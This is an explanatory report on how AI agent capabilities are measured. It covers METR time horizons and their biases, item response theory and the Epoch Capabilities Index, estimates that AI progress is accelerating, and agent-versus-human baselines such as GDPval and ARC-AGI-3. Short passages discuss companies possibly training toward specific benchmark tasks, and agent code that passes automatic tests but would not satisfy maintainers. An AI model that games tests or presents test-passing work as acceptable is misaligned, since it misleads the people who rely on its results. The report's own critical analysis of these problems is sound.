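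When the correlation is weak, a small change in an agent's success rate can change its horizon greatly. Suppose that in the formula b is only 0.1 and a is 1, so that the agent succeeds on 73% of one-minute tasks. Its 50% horizon is then 2^10 minutes, or 17 hours. If a rises to 1.2, success on one-minute tasks rises by only 4 points, to 77%, but the horizon quadruples to 2^12 minutes, or 68 hours. In fields where the method works, METR reports similar exponential trends but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

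### Errors in the human times and in the curve

Human times are noisy even for software tasks. Barry (2026), in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, a research note for METR, compared tasks that several people had completed. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of a task's "true" length, which Barry took from the geometric mean, and 80% of estimated lengths were within a factor of four. A task estimated at eight hours could therefore easily take two.

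These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated. The top of the scale is therefore probably exaggerated, and so are the best models' 50% horizons. Barry tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed and extrapolating back to zero noise. This lowered the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but anything from no reduction to 60% was possible. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered their horizons by only 10 to 15%, so a few wildly overestimated tasks can't account for the full 30%.

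There is also an error in the other direction, because METR averages only the successful times. Someone who gives up on a task after ten hours would have needed more than ten hours to finish, but the average leaves out that attempt. About half of the attempts at longer tasks fail, so a lot of information is missing. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from late November, took the failed attempts into account, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

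Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because if all human times are too long by the same factor, so are all horizons, and correcting them moves the whole line down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. The slope changes only if that factor grows or shrinks with the length of the task. If the true time is proportional to the listed time raised to the power k, the number of doublings per year is multiplied by k. With k = 1.2, a doubling time of 3.6 months would really be 3 months.

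ErnestScribbler describes one way this could happen. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners, the times for those tasks are too short compared with the rest, and k is above 1. Nobody outside METR can test that unless METR releases more data. So no check that was possible with the public data has overturned the doubling time, and the most plausible remaining bias would mean that true progress is faster than the chart shows.

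The fitted curve also introduces errors. Barry gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours. If the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have dropped to 9 hours, even though its performance would have been strictly better. Under a logistic curve, failures on very easy tasks are extremely unlikely, so a handful of them forces the whole curve to be shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. A mistake in METR's fitting also made the curves too shallow for a time, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

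Barry refitted the results with many other curves. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. He considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve, often a factor of two in both directions and more for Opus 4.6. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers that model's horizon from 12 hours to 7, mainly because this removes its high scores on five RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

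Published corrections to the 80% horizon change it in opposite directions. Barry's alternatives mostly lengthen it. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because they hold for a task of typical difficulty and ignore how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with Nguyen and Fithian, who define a horizon by the success rate averaged over all tasks of a given length, which already includes that variation, and treat METR's regression as an estimate of that average. While this is in dispute, the 50% horizon is safer to quote.

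Moss also questions how far anyone can extend the trend. Steady exponential growth fitted METR's data no better than accelerating growth or two other curves, yet the forecasts differ a great deal. Under steady growth, models would reach a horizon of 125 years between mid-2031 and late 2033. Under accelerating growth, they could reach it as early as mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues ruled out some alternatives, such as horizons that grow by a fixed number of minutes per year, but they couldn't tell from the data they had then whether the doubling time was shrinking.

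### Realism of the tasks and choice of baseliners

Other critics accept the arithmetic but object to what people conclude from it. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* (2026), published by the outlet Transformer, criticizes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share the chart, often implying that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Most knowledge work is not much like a clean software task with an automatic grader.

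METR agrees with much of this. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether resources are limited or the environment changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at similar speeds on messier and cleaner tasks, and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is decent evidence that progress isn't confined to tidy problems, though a program can grade even the messiest of these tasks.

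Agents do worse when people judge their work than when a program does. METR's *Notes*, an index of its shorter research updates, summarizes a March 2026 test with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes and other changes to open-source software. The software's maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the automatic tests. This affects the level of the horizon more clearly than its growth, since a constant gap between passing tests and being acceptable would again leave the growth rate unchanged.

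A different worry is that AI companies train for exactly this kind of task. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models at the time, most of them cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning problems. Companies were openly working on both skills. A company could buy training data for such tasks, and if its model then solved one or two more of the 14, the model's horizon would rise considerably. shash42 argues that the chart measures what companies concentrate on and may overstate progress elsewhere, but doesn't accuse any of them of gaming it on purpose. METR's larger suites have made the horizon less dependent on single tasks, but they still consist mainly of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks.

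The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's baseliners are skilled but new to each task. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters using a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Hired contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success fitted the contractors' times and was worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held generally, a two-hour horizon would correspond to work that takes an experienced insider between 7 and 24 minutes.

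METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and it says that its times probably overestimate how long an expert who already knows the project would need. This definition is fair, but it makes an agent's success on a two-hour task much less impressive to an employer whose staff have worked on the same project for years.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a day of anyone's job, let alone a particular share of all jobs. The human reference is a newcomer, the tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Observations of agents on real tasks inside AI companies give much shorter horizons than METR's chart.

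### Tasks too long to time

As agents' time horizons grow, tests need longer tasks, and timing people on them becomes very expensive. Two attempts at each of fifty 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours, more than all the human attempts in the original study combined, and many of the attempts would fail. This is why the lengths of the longest tasks are estimated rather than timed, and why METR labeled measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its January 2026 suite.

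Money may not be the only obstacle. Cotra sees most very long software projects as bundles of shorter tasks, and so doubts that a time horizon of several weeks is a meaningful quantity. Several people can't usefully split a one-hour debugging job, because each step depends on the one before. But in a month-long project, one person can build the checkout page of a web shop while another builds the inventory panel, and the project may even go better for it.

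Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because they could easily be divided among a thousand people. Real projects are harder to classify. If an agent can reliably do 80-hour tasks, and other agents can divide a project into pieces of that size and keep good records, the group might finish a project of any length. The group's time horizon would then be unlimited, even though no single agent had become more capable. Cotra thinks this could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects but probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

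One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring such tasks instead by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that a thousand people could finish in a day would then count as a one-day task, however many hours they worked in total.

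## Levels estimated from the agents' own results

Evaluators can estimate difficulty from agents' results even if nobody has timed or labeled the tasks. A task that only strong agents pass is probably harder than one that nearly all agents pass. But evaluators don't know in advance which agents are strong, and an agent may have a high success rate only because its tasks were easy. Item response theory deals with this by estimating the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

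### The Rasch model

The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, uses the same logistic curve as before, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))), with one ability θ for each agent and one difficulty b for each task. The evaluator records passes and failures in a table with a row for each agent and a column for each task. A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. With 20 agents and 100 tasks, it estimates 20 abilities and 100 difficulties from 2,000 results.

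The model assumes that if one task is harder than another, it is harder by the same amount for every agent. Suppose an agent passes one task in 80% of its runs and a second task in 50%. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the first and 1 to 1 on the second, so they are a quarter as high on the second. The same should be true of a weaker agent, so if it passes the first task in 50% of its runs, it should pass the second in 20%. If the weaker agent does better on the second task than on the first, the model doesn't fit these tasks.

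Only the difference θ − b enters the formula. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes none of the predictions, so the data can't determine where zero is. The evaluator has to choose it, for example by giving one task a difficulty of zero. An ability of zero then means that an agent passes this task half the time, not that it has no ability.

### A slope for each task

Some tasks separate strong agents from weak ones sharply, while others do so poorly, perhaps because a lucky guess is enough to pass. The two-parameter model allows for this by giving each task a slope, a:

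P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The *Methodology* page of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, illustrates the slope with two benchmarks, or standard tests. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on Epoch AI's scale.

| Ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
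|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is better at separating models near 145. But by the same formula, a model at 165 would score 98% on ARC-AGI and only 83% on WeirdML, so WeirdML remains useful for longer.

Once the model includes slopes, the data can't determine the unit of the scale either. If the evaluator doubles all abilities and difficulties and halves all slopes, the predictions stay the same. Temperature scales like Celsius also have an arbitrary zero and unit, which is why Celsius needs two fixed points, traditionally the freezing and boiling points of water.

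### Linking two tests

An item response model can put results from different tests on one scale if some agents have taken more than one of them. This is called linking. Suppose agent A has taken an old test and a new one, while agent B has taken only the new one. Suppose also that the Rasch model holds and that all tasks within a test are equally hard.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% (odds of 9) | 20% (odds of 0.25) |
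| Agent B | not tested | 60% (odds of 1.5) |

A's odds of success are 36 times as high on the old test as on the new one. Under the Rasch model, the same factor applies to B, so B's odds on the old test should be 1.5 × 36 = 54 to 1, an expected score of about 98%. The new test is 2.20 + 1.39 ≈ 3.58 logits harder than the old one (the two terms are rounded).

Evaluators can now compare B with agents that took only the old, easy test. If agent C scored 50% on that test, B's odds of success are 54 times C's, even though the two have never attempted the same task.

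Every link adds error. If each of the three scores in the table comes from 100 independent tasks, their standard errors combine to 0.46 logits, and the 95% confidence interval for B's expected score on the old test is about 96% to 99%.

The larger risk is assuming that one ability drives success on both tests. Suppose A's developer trained it on tasks like those in the old test, and A would otherwise have scored only 70% there. The factor would then be about 9 instead of 36, and B's expected score would be 93%. A's training makes the new test look harder than it is, which makes B look too strong compared with C. If the tests measured unrelated skills, the calculation would still produce a number, but a meaningless one. To notice the problem, evaluators need more than one agent that took both tests, so that they can check whether the factor is roughly the same for all of them.

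### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) linked 38 benchmarks in this way, using 1,324 scores from 179 models, only about a fifth of all possible pairs of model and benchmark. An early model and a recent one may have no benchmark in common, but they can still be compared through models released between them, which were tested on both older and newer benchmarks.

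They used the two-parameter formula, but replaced the single task with a whole benchmark and the probability of success with the benchmark's average score. The slope then reflects how much the questions within a benchmark vary in difficulty. Using averages let them include benchmarks that don't publish results for each question, but it makes the weights somewhat arbitrary. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any data.

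Epoch AI publishes an updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which now covers 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, the range where scores are most informative. Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that ECI values are meaningful only when compared between models. A model's value can also change when new results are added, even if none of them are for that model.

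Epoch AI's list of ECI scores includes these models, most of which held the record when they came out:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | none (fixed) |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

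The index covers a wider range than any single benchmark could, but it is less useful for ranking models with similar scores. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 are less than a point apart, and each has an interval about six points wide.

The index also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts ability into a horizon, using about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. The ability estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 3 hours, between METR's estimates from its first and second suites. Some agreement is unsurprising, though, because both measures rise steadily with a model's release date.

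Difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are less reliable. Ho and colleagues think their model overestimates the difficulty of the newest ones, because nearly all scores on them are still close to zero.

### Measuring whether progress has sped up

Researchers can use a single long series of scores to look for changes in the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. They are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The best score among models without this training rose by only 6 points a year.

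Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a similar break in METR's time horizons and in an index built from single math questions. A fourth index, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and math, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results.

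Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test how well their method detects such changes. When they doubled the simulated pace of progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when they left the pace unchanged, it still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. They recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated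 that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate is a ratio of two growth rates, so it doesn't depend on the scale's arbitrary zero or unit. The choice of data matters much more. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

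The AECI and the ECI also contain different benchmarks. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, the AECI is based on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, and has too few links to the public ones for its scores to be directly comparable with the ECI's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in math influences Epoch AI's more.

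Epoch AI's public scores suggest a smaller speed-up. The record rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 150.3 in October 2025, or about 13 points a year, and then to 162.5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year. The later pace is 1.4 times the earlier one, which matches METR's figure for all companies. But the scores have margins of about three points, and Epoch AI describes the whole period as a straight line. A speed-up at Anthropic seems likely, but the public evidence leaves it uncertain whether the pace has doubled. METR saw more evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

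Gregory Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Saying that progress has sped up requires a scale on which each unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, and Lewis argues that no such scale exists for AI. Lewis accepts that benchmark scores can roughly rank models, but not that they show how much better one model is than another.

The Rasch model itself shows why this is hard to answer. If u = e^θ and v = e^b, the formula becomes

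P = u / (u + v)

This makes exactly the same predictions. But if an agent's θ rises by the same amount every year, its u grows exponentially, and no test result can show which scale is right. The 1.9 is therefore best understood as a statement about odds. Models' odds of success on a typical benchmark in the index now grow by the same factor in one year as they previously did in nearly two. This helps predict when models will pass a given test, but it doesn't show that they are becoming more useful or dangerous twice as fast as before.

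### Levels cut from success rates

Test designers can also use agents' results to sort tasks into levels without fitting a statistical model. In *MobileGym*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this for 256 tasks on a simulated smartphone, such as sending messages or looking up orders. They ran eight reference models and calculated each task's average success rate and average progress rate, which is the share of the task's subtasks that the models completed.

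| Level | Success rate | Progress rate | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | At least 75% | At least 75% | 20 |
| L2 | At least 25% | At least 50% | 73 |
| L3 | Any | At least 25% | 83 |
| L4 | Any | Below 25% | 80 |

Each task goes into the first level whose conditions it meets. Wu and colleagues then tested nine agents, and every agent's success rate fell from each level to the next. This is weaker evidence than it would be if designers had set the levels, because results from most of the nine agents were used to set them, and a task is in L4 because these models did badly on it. The difference between agents is more informative at the top level, where Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 21.9% of the time and no other agent more than 6.2%.

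The levels also depend on the choice of reference models. Five of the eight are small and specialized, and the other three are much larger. A task that all three large models pass and all five small ones fail has a success rate of 37.5%, which puts it in L2 or L3. If Wu and colleagues had used only the large models, the same task would be in L1. They therefore describe the levels as diagnostic rather than as a property of the tasks.

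An item response model is less sensitive to which agents took the test because it accounts for each agent's ability. If the Rasch model held exactly, results from strong and weak agents would give the same differences in difficulty between tasks, apart from chance. In practice, agents are good at different tasks, so the estimates still depend on which agents took the test.

### Cheaper tests from tasks of middling difficulty

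Past results can also show which tasks are worth running. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, proposes testing new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts passed. By the formula p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, a run at either end of this range gives 84% as much information as one at 50%. Running fewer tasks could save considerable money, since running one agent on the benchmarks that Ndzomga took from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* costs a median of about $800.

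Ndzomga tried this on eight agent benchmarks. The study selected tasks using some agents' results and tested the selection on other agents, so that the agents being ranked didn't influence which tasks were chosen. The filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks while largely preserving the ranking. Even in the hardest test, with agents whose scaffold was missing from the earlier data, the best selection method ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly. Random samples of the same size sometimes did well too, but their quality varied a lot between samples.

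Predictions of the full score were less reliable. They explained 90% of the variation when the study held out one agent at a time, but only 65% when it held out a whole scaffold. A shortened test is therefore good enough to choose between two agents, but not to report what percentage of the full test either would pass.

The filter also needs enough suitable tasks. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four in the band, so Ndzomga left it out of the main results. A new agent's chance of passing a task may also differ from the pass rate in earlier attempts. Under the Rasch model, an agent three logits above the average would pass 95% of the tasks that half of earlier attempts passed. The filter therefore works best for agents of average strength, and Ndzomga recommends going back to the full test after a major jump in capability.

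### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets levels by rating what each question demands, rather than by using agents' results. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics, each describing levels of one demand, such as reasoning or knowledge of a particular field. A language model reads each question and rates it on every rubric, where 0 means no demand. Two questions can get different ratings even if the same share of models pass both, for example when one needs a lot of reasoning and hardly any knowledge and the other needs the reverse.

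The researchers use the models' results only afterward. For each demand, they look at how a model's success rate falls as the level rises, and define its ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. This gives each model a profile of abilities instead of a single score. In a study of 15 language models and 63 kinds of task, these ratings predicted success on individual questions better than methods that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially for kinds of task that were new to the predictor.

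Levels of this kind don't change when stronger models appear, and they show why a question is hard. But they depend on the rubrics and on the model that applies them. The study also used benchmark questions for language models, so it doesn't show how well a rater could judge a task that takes an agent hundreds of steps. Much of the difficulty of such a task may only become apparent along the way.

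### One score for several abilities, and no human reference

The ECI represents ability as a single number, which predicts scores reasonably well, but the exceptions follow a pattern. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Some of Google's Gemini models did the opposite.

To show such differences, Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for math, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports these scores for two leading models:

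| Model | Overall | Math | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not stated | 167 |

The overall score would mislead someone choosing a model for programming. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that its scores for individual fields can't show whether models are improving faster in math or in software, because the method makes every field's scores rise at the same overall pace as the general index.

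A high score also doesn't show how a model compares with people, since the difficulties in the index come only from AI results. Adding human scores to the same scale doesn't work well, because no single order of difficulty fits both groups. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI and little better than chance on the science questions of GPQA, while many models show the reverse.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore estimates four abilities for each test taker: fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. The test takers include nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four-ability version predicted held-out scores much better than one with a single ability. In the paper's main results,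 the best AI models are above every human group in scientific knowledge, below the experts in fluid intelligence, and, as of August 2026, about level with a skilled generalist on agentic tasks.

The agentic comparison is the least certain. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the statistical model produced a single set of abilities only with two added assumptions: that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new versions of an AI model tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of the ten estimation runs placed the human groups lower on agentic tasks than the other six did, which would mean that AI soon passes all of them. Both results fit the data equally well because the human scores for agentic tasks come from only a handful of measurements.

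## Experiments that compare agents with people

An index built from agents' results alone can't show how agents compare with people, so evaluators who want that comparison have to give people the same tasks. But people's scores depend on who takes the test and under what conditions.

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much test conditions affect human scores. It used 960 questions about pictures from ten tests of vision-language models (AI models that accept images as well as text). Participants saw some pictures for only 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and answered 67% of these questions correctly. For the other pictures, they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, and answered 81% correctly. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat the human score from the brief viewing, but only 6 beat the score from the unlimited viewing.

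### What goes into a human baseline

"Human level" can refer to very different people. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for agents, uses members of the public. METR's original time-horizon study used professionals with about five years of experience, and OpenAI's GDPval, a test of office work, uses people with an average of 14 years.

The number of people matters separately from the number of trials. *This House Debates AI*, by Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, compared the debating skill of a language model with that of 20 experienced debaters, who held 100 debates against it. Five raters judged each debate without knowing which side was the model. This gives 500 ratings but only 20 debaters. If those 20 happen to be unusually strong or weak, more ratings won't correct for it.

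Pay affects who takes part and how hard they try. Specialists are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would easily cost more than $1 million, or over $300 an hour. A flat fee gives baseliners little reason to persist with a frustrating task, and a bonus for speed may lead them to submit the first version that works. Online participants may not pay attention, so Kang and colleagues included eight attention checks. Of their 100 main online participants, 84 passed all eight.

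People and agents also need comparable tasks and tools. In most of the experiment, Kang and colleagues gave participants two possible answers per question. When they restored the original choice of up to five, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. On V*, a test of finding small details in large images, the published human score is 99%, but their participants reached only 61% even with unlimited viewing time. They suggest that some details were too small to make out on a screen of fixed size. A model may therefore beat people on such questions only because it had a clearer view of the image.

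Prior knowledge can matter even more. METR's hired contractors took many times as long as the code's maintainers, so an agent could easily be faster than one group and slower than the other. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count failed attempts. METR leaves them out of its human times.

### An invented example

Suppose five experts each spend eight hours on a programming problem scored from 0 to 100. They score 0, 30, 60, 80 and 90, with the 0 going to someone whose program never ran. An agent attempts the same problem five times and scores 30, 45, 60, 80 and 95.

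| Human figure | Agent figure | The agent is |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all five: 52 | Mean: 62 | above |
| Median: 60 | Median: 60 | level |
| Mean of the four whose program ran: 65 | Mean: 62 | below |
| Best person: 90 | Mean: 62 | below |
| Best person: 90 | Best run: 95 | above |

The first row is relevant to an employer who would otherwise pick one of these experts at random, and the fourth to someone who wonders whether the agent could replace the strongest expert. The last row is relevant only if someone can tell which of the agent's runs is the best, which is easy when a program can score them and may be very hard otherwise.

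The best human score also depends on how many people took part. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the best score among 5 people would average 83, and the best among 50 would average 98. An evaluator could therefore turn an agent's win into a loss by recruiting more people who are no better on average.

With only five people, even the comparison of means is unreliable. The standard deviation of their scores is 37 points, so the standard error of the human mean is 37 / sqrt(5), or about 17 points, which is larger than the agent's 10-point lead.

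### Equal time budgets

One way to make a comparison fair is to give people and agents the same number of hours. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. 61 experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. A program scored the solutions on a scale where the solution everyone started with scored 0 and a strong reference solution scored 1.

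The winner depended on the time budget:

| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

METR added together the time from several human attempts and counted the best one, so 32 hours of human work meant the best of four eight-hour attempts. It also split the agents' time into separate runs and counted the best run.

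Agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which gave them an early lead, but the experts made better use of additional time. Agents would have looked far better than the experts if METR had published only the two-hour result, and clearly worse if it had published only the 32-hour result.

The agents used models from 2024, so the crossing point of about eight hours is out of date. Any single time limit can still favor one side, though. For the same amount of time, the agents' runs also cost much less than the experts' work, so with equal spending the agents could have made many more attempts.

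### Experts who judge finished work

GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, uses human judges because no program can reliably score work such as a legal brief or a plan for a patient's care. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work and completed each one. Other experts from the same occupation compare the professional's work with a model's, without being told which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

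In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying in about 48% of comparisons. GPT-5.2 reached 71% in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 reached 83% in March 2026. OpenAI reported no result for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, according to an October 2026 article from the news site EconoTimes.

These percentages count ties in the model's favor, so a model that equals the professionals will score above 50% if there are any ties. If judges call a tie in 20% of comparisons, two equally good workers will each win 40%, so each will win or tie 60%. In general, equal performance gives a score of 50% plus half the share of ties. GPT-5.4's 83% is above that level unless about two-thirds or more of the comparisons were ties.

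The judges are also fallible. OpenAI found that two judges agreed on a comparison only about 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence about which piece of work is better. Random disagreements largely average out over many tasks, but a shared bias would not. For example, judges may prefer tidy formatting or recognize a model's style even though the work is unlabeled.

### Percentiles of past contestants

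Evaluators can avoid recruiting people if enough people have already done the tasks. MLE-bench, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, reuses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate machine-learning model. An agent builds a model for the same problem, a program scores it, and the evaluators look up where that score would have ranked in the original competition. The agent's overall score is the share of competitions in which it would have won a medal.

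In the original study, the best agent, which used OpenAI's o1-preview, reached at least a bronze medal in 17% of the competitions with one attempt at each. With eight attempts at each, it did so at least once in 34%.

The percentile needed for a Kaggle bronze medal depends on the size of the competition. Bronze goes to the top 40% when there are fewer than 100 teams and to the top 10% when there are 1,000 or more. Effort also varies, since some contestants submitted a single quick entry and others worked on the problem for weeks. Beating the median Kaggle team may therefore be a much weaker result than beating the median professional, while a gold medal in a large competition may be a much stronger one.

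The agents and the contestants also worked under different conditions. The agents had 24 hours per competition, much less than many contestants had, but they could use methods invented since the competition. They might also have seen winning solutions in their training data, because contestants often publish them. Kaggle keeps the original answers private, so OpenAI had to create new test sets for many competitions, and the agents and contestants were not always scored on the same data. The method provides a very large comparison group at almost no cost, but the evaluators cannot control how those people worked.

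### Efficiency in actions

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) compares how efficiently people and agents learn something new. The test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, has 135 games on a grid of colored cells. The player has to discover the rules and the goal of each game by trying things out. The 25 public games are only for demonstration, and official scores come from the private ones.

Ten members of the public try each game. For every stage of a game, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and the person in the middle sets the baseline. If the number of people is even, it takes the less efficient of the two in the middle. When the baseline is h actions and an agent needs a actions, the agent's score for that stage is

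(h / a)^2

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. An agent can get a little extra credit for beating the baseline, but this can't make up for stages it never completes. Later stages count more. In a game with five stages, the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5.

An agent can get a higher total than another while solving less, so the total is not a share of games solved. An agent that completes everything but takes 26% more actions than the baseline scores 63%. One that matches the baseline on the first four of five stages but never completes the fifth scores 67%, because the completed stages carry 10 of the 15 points of weight.

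An average participant would probably score well below 100%. The foundation states that people can solve all the games, but it required only two of the ten participants to finish each one. Many participants failed to finish some games, and the baseline for a stage comes only from people who completed it.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard scaffold, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with another scaffold, called a provider adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with such an adapter. In the foundation's separate competition, whose winning programs can run offline, the best team scored 72.56%.

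Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect score to the scaffold (or "harness"). The scaffold clearly matters. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described two settings that let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history so that it could continue. With these settings, it completed all six stages of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had gotten past the first. But the settings only tripled a low overall score, so the model must matter too.

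It is unclear which scaffold makes the comparison with people fair. People remember what they tried and why, so an agent that loses its reasoning after each move has a handicap that no participant had. But the foundation wants to measure a model's general ability, not the skill of someone who writes a scaffold for these particular games. One custom scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0% to 97.1% but left it at 0% on another. A general memory function isn't tailored to particular games in this way, so if the provider adapter contains nothing specific to the games, the higher score is probably the fairer comparison.

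ARC Prize also announced that GPT-6 Astra surpasses human performance on 96% of the stages, in a post quoted in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). If that figure covers all stages, it must come from the runs with the adapter, because an agent that beat the baseline on 96% of them would score above 90%. Marcus calls the result impressive but expects the model to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

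Counting actions also favors agents in one respect, because there is no limit on how long a model can think between moves. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,000 for 55 games, or about $470 per game. The designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, so people would still be far ahead if the test measured cost instead of actions.

### METR's comparisons of November 2026

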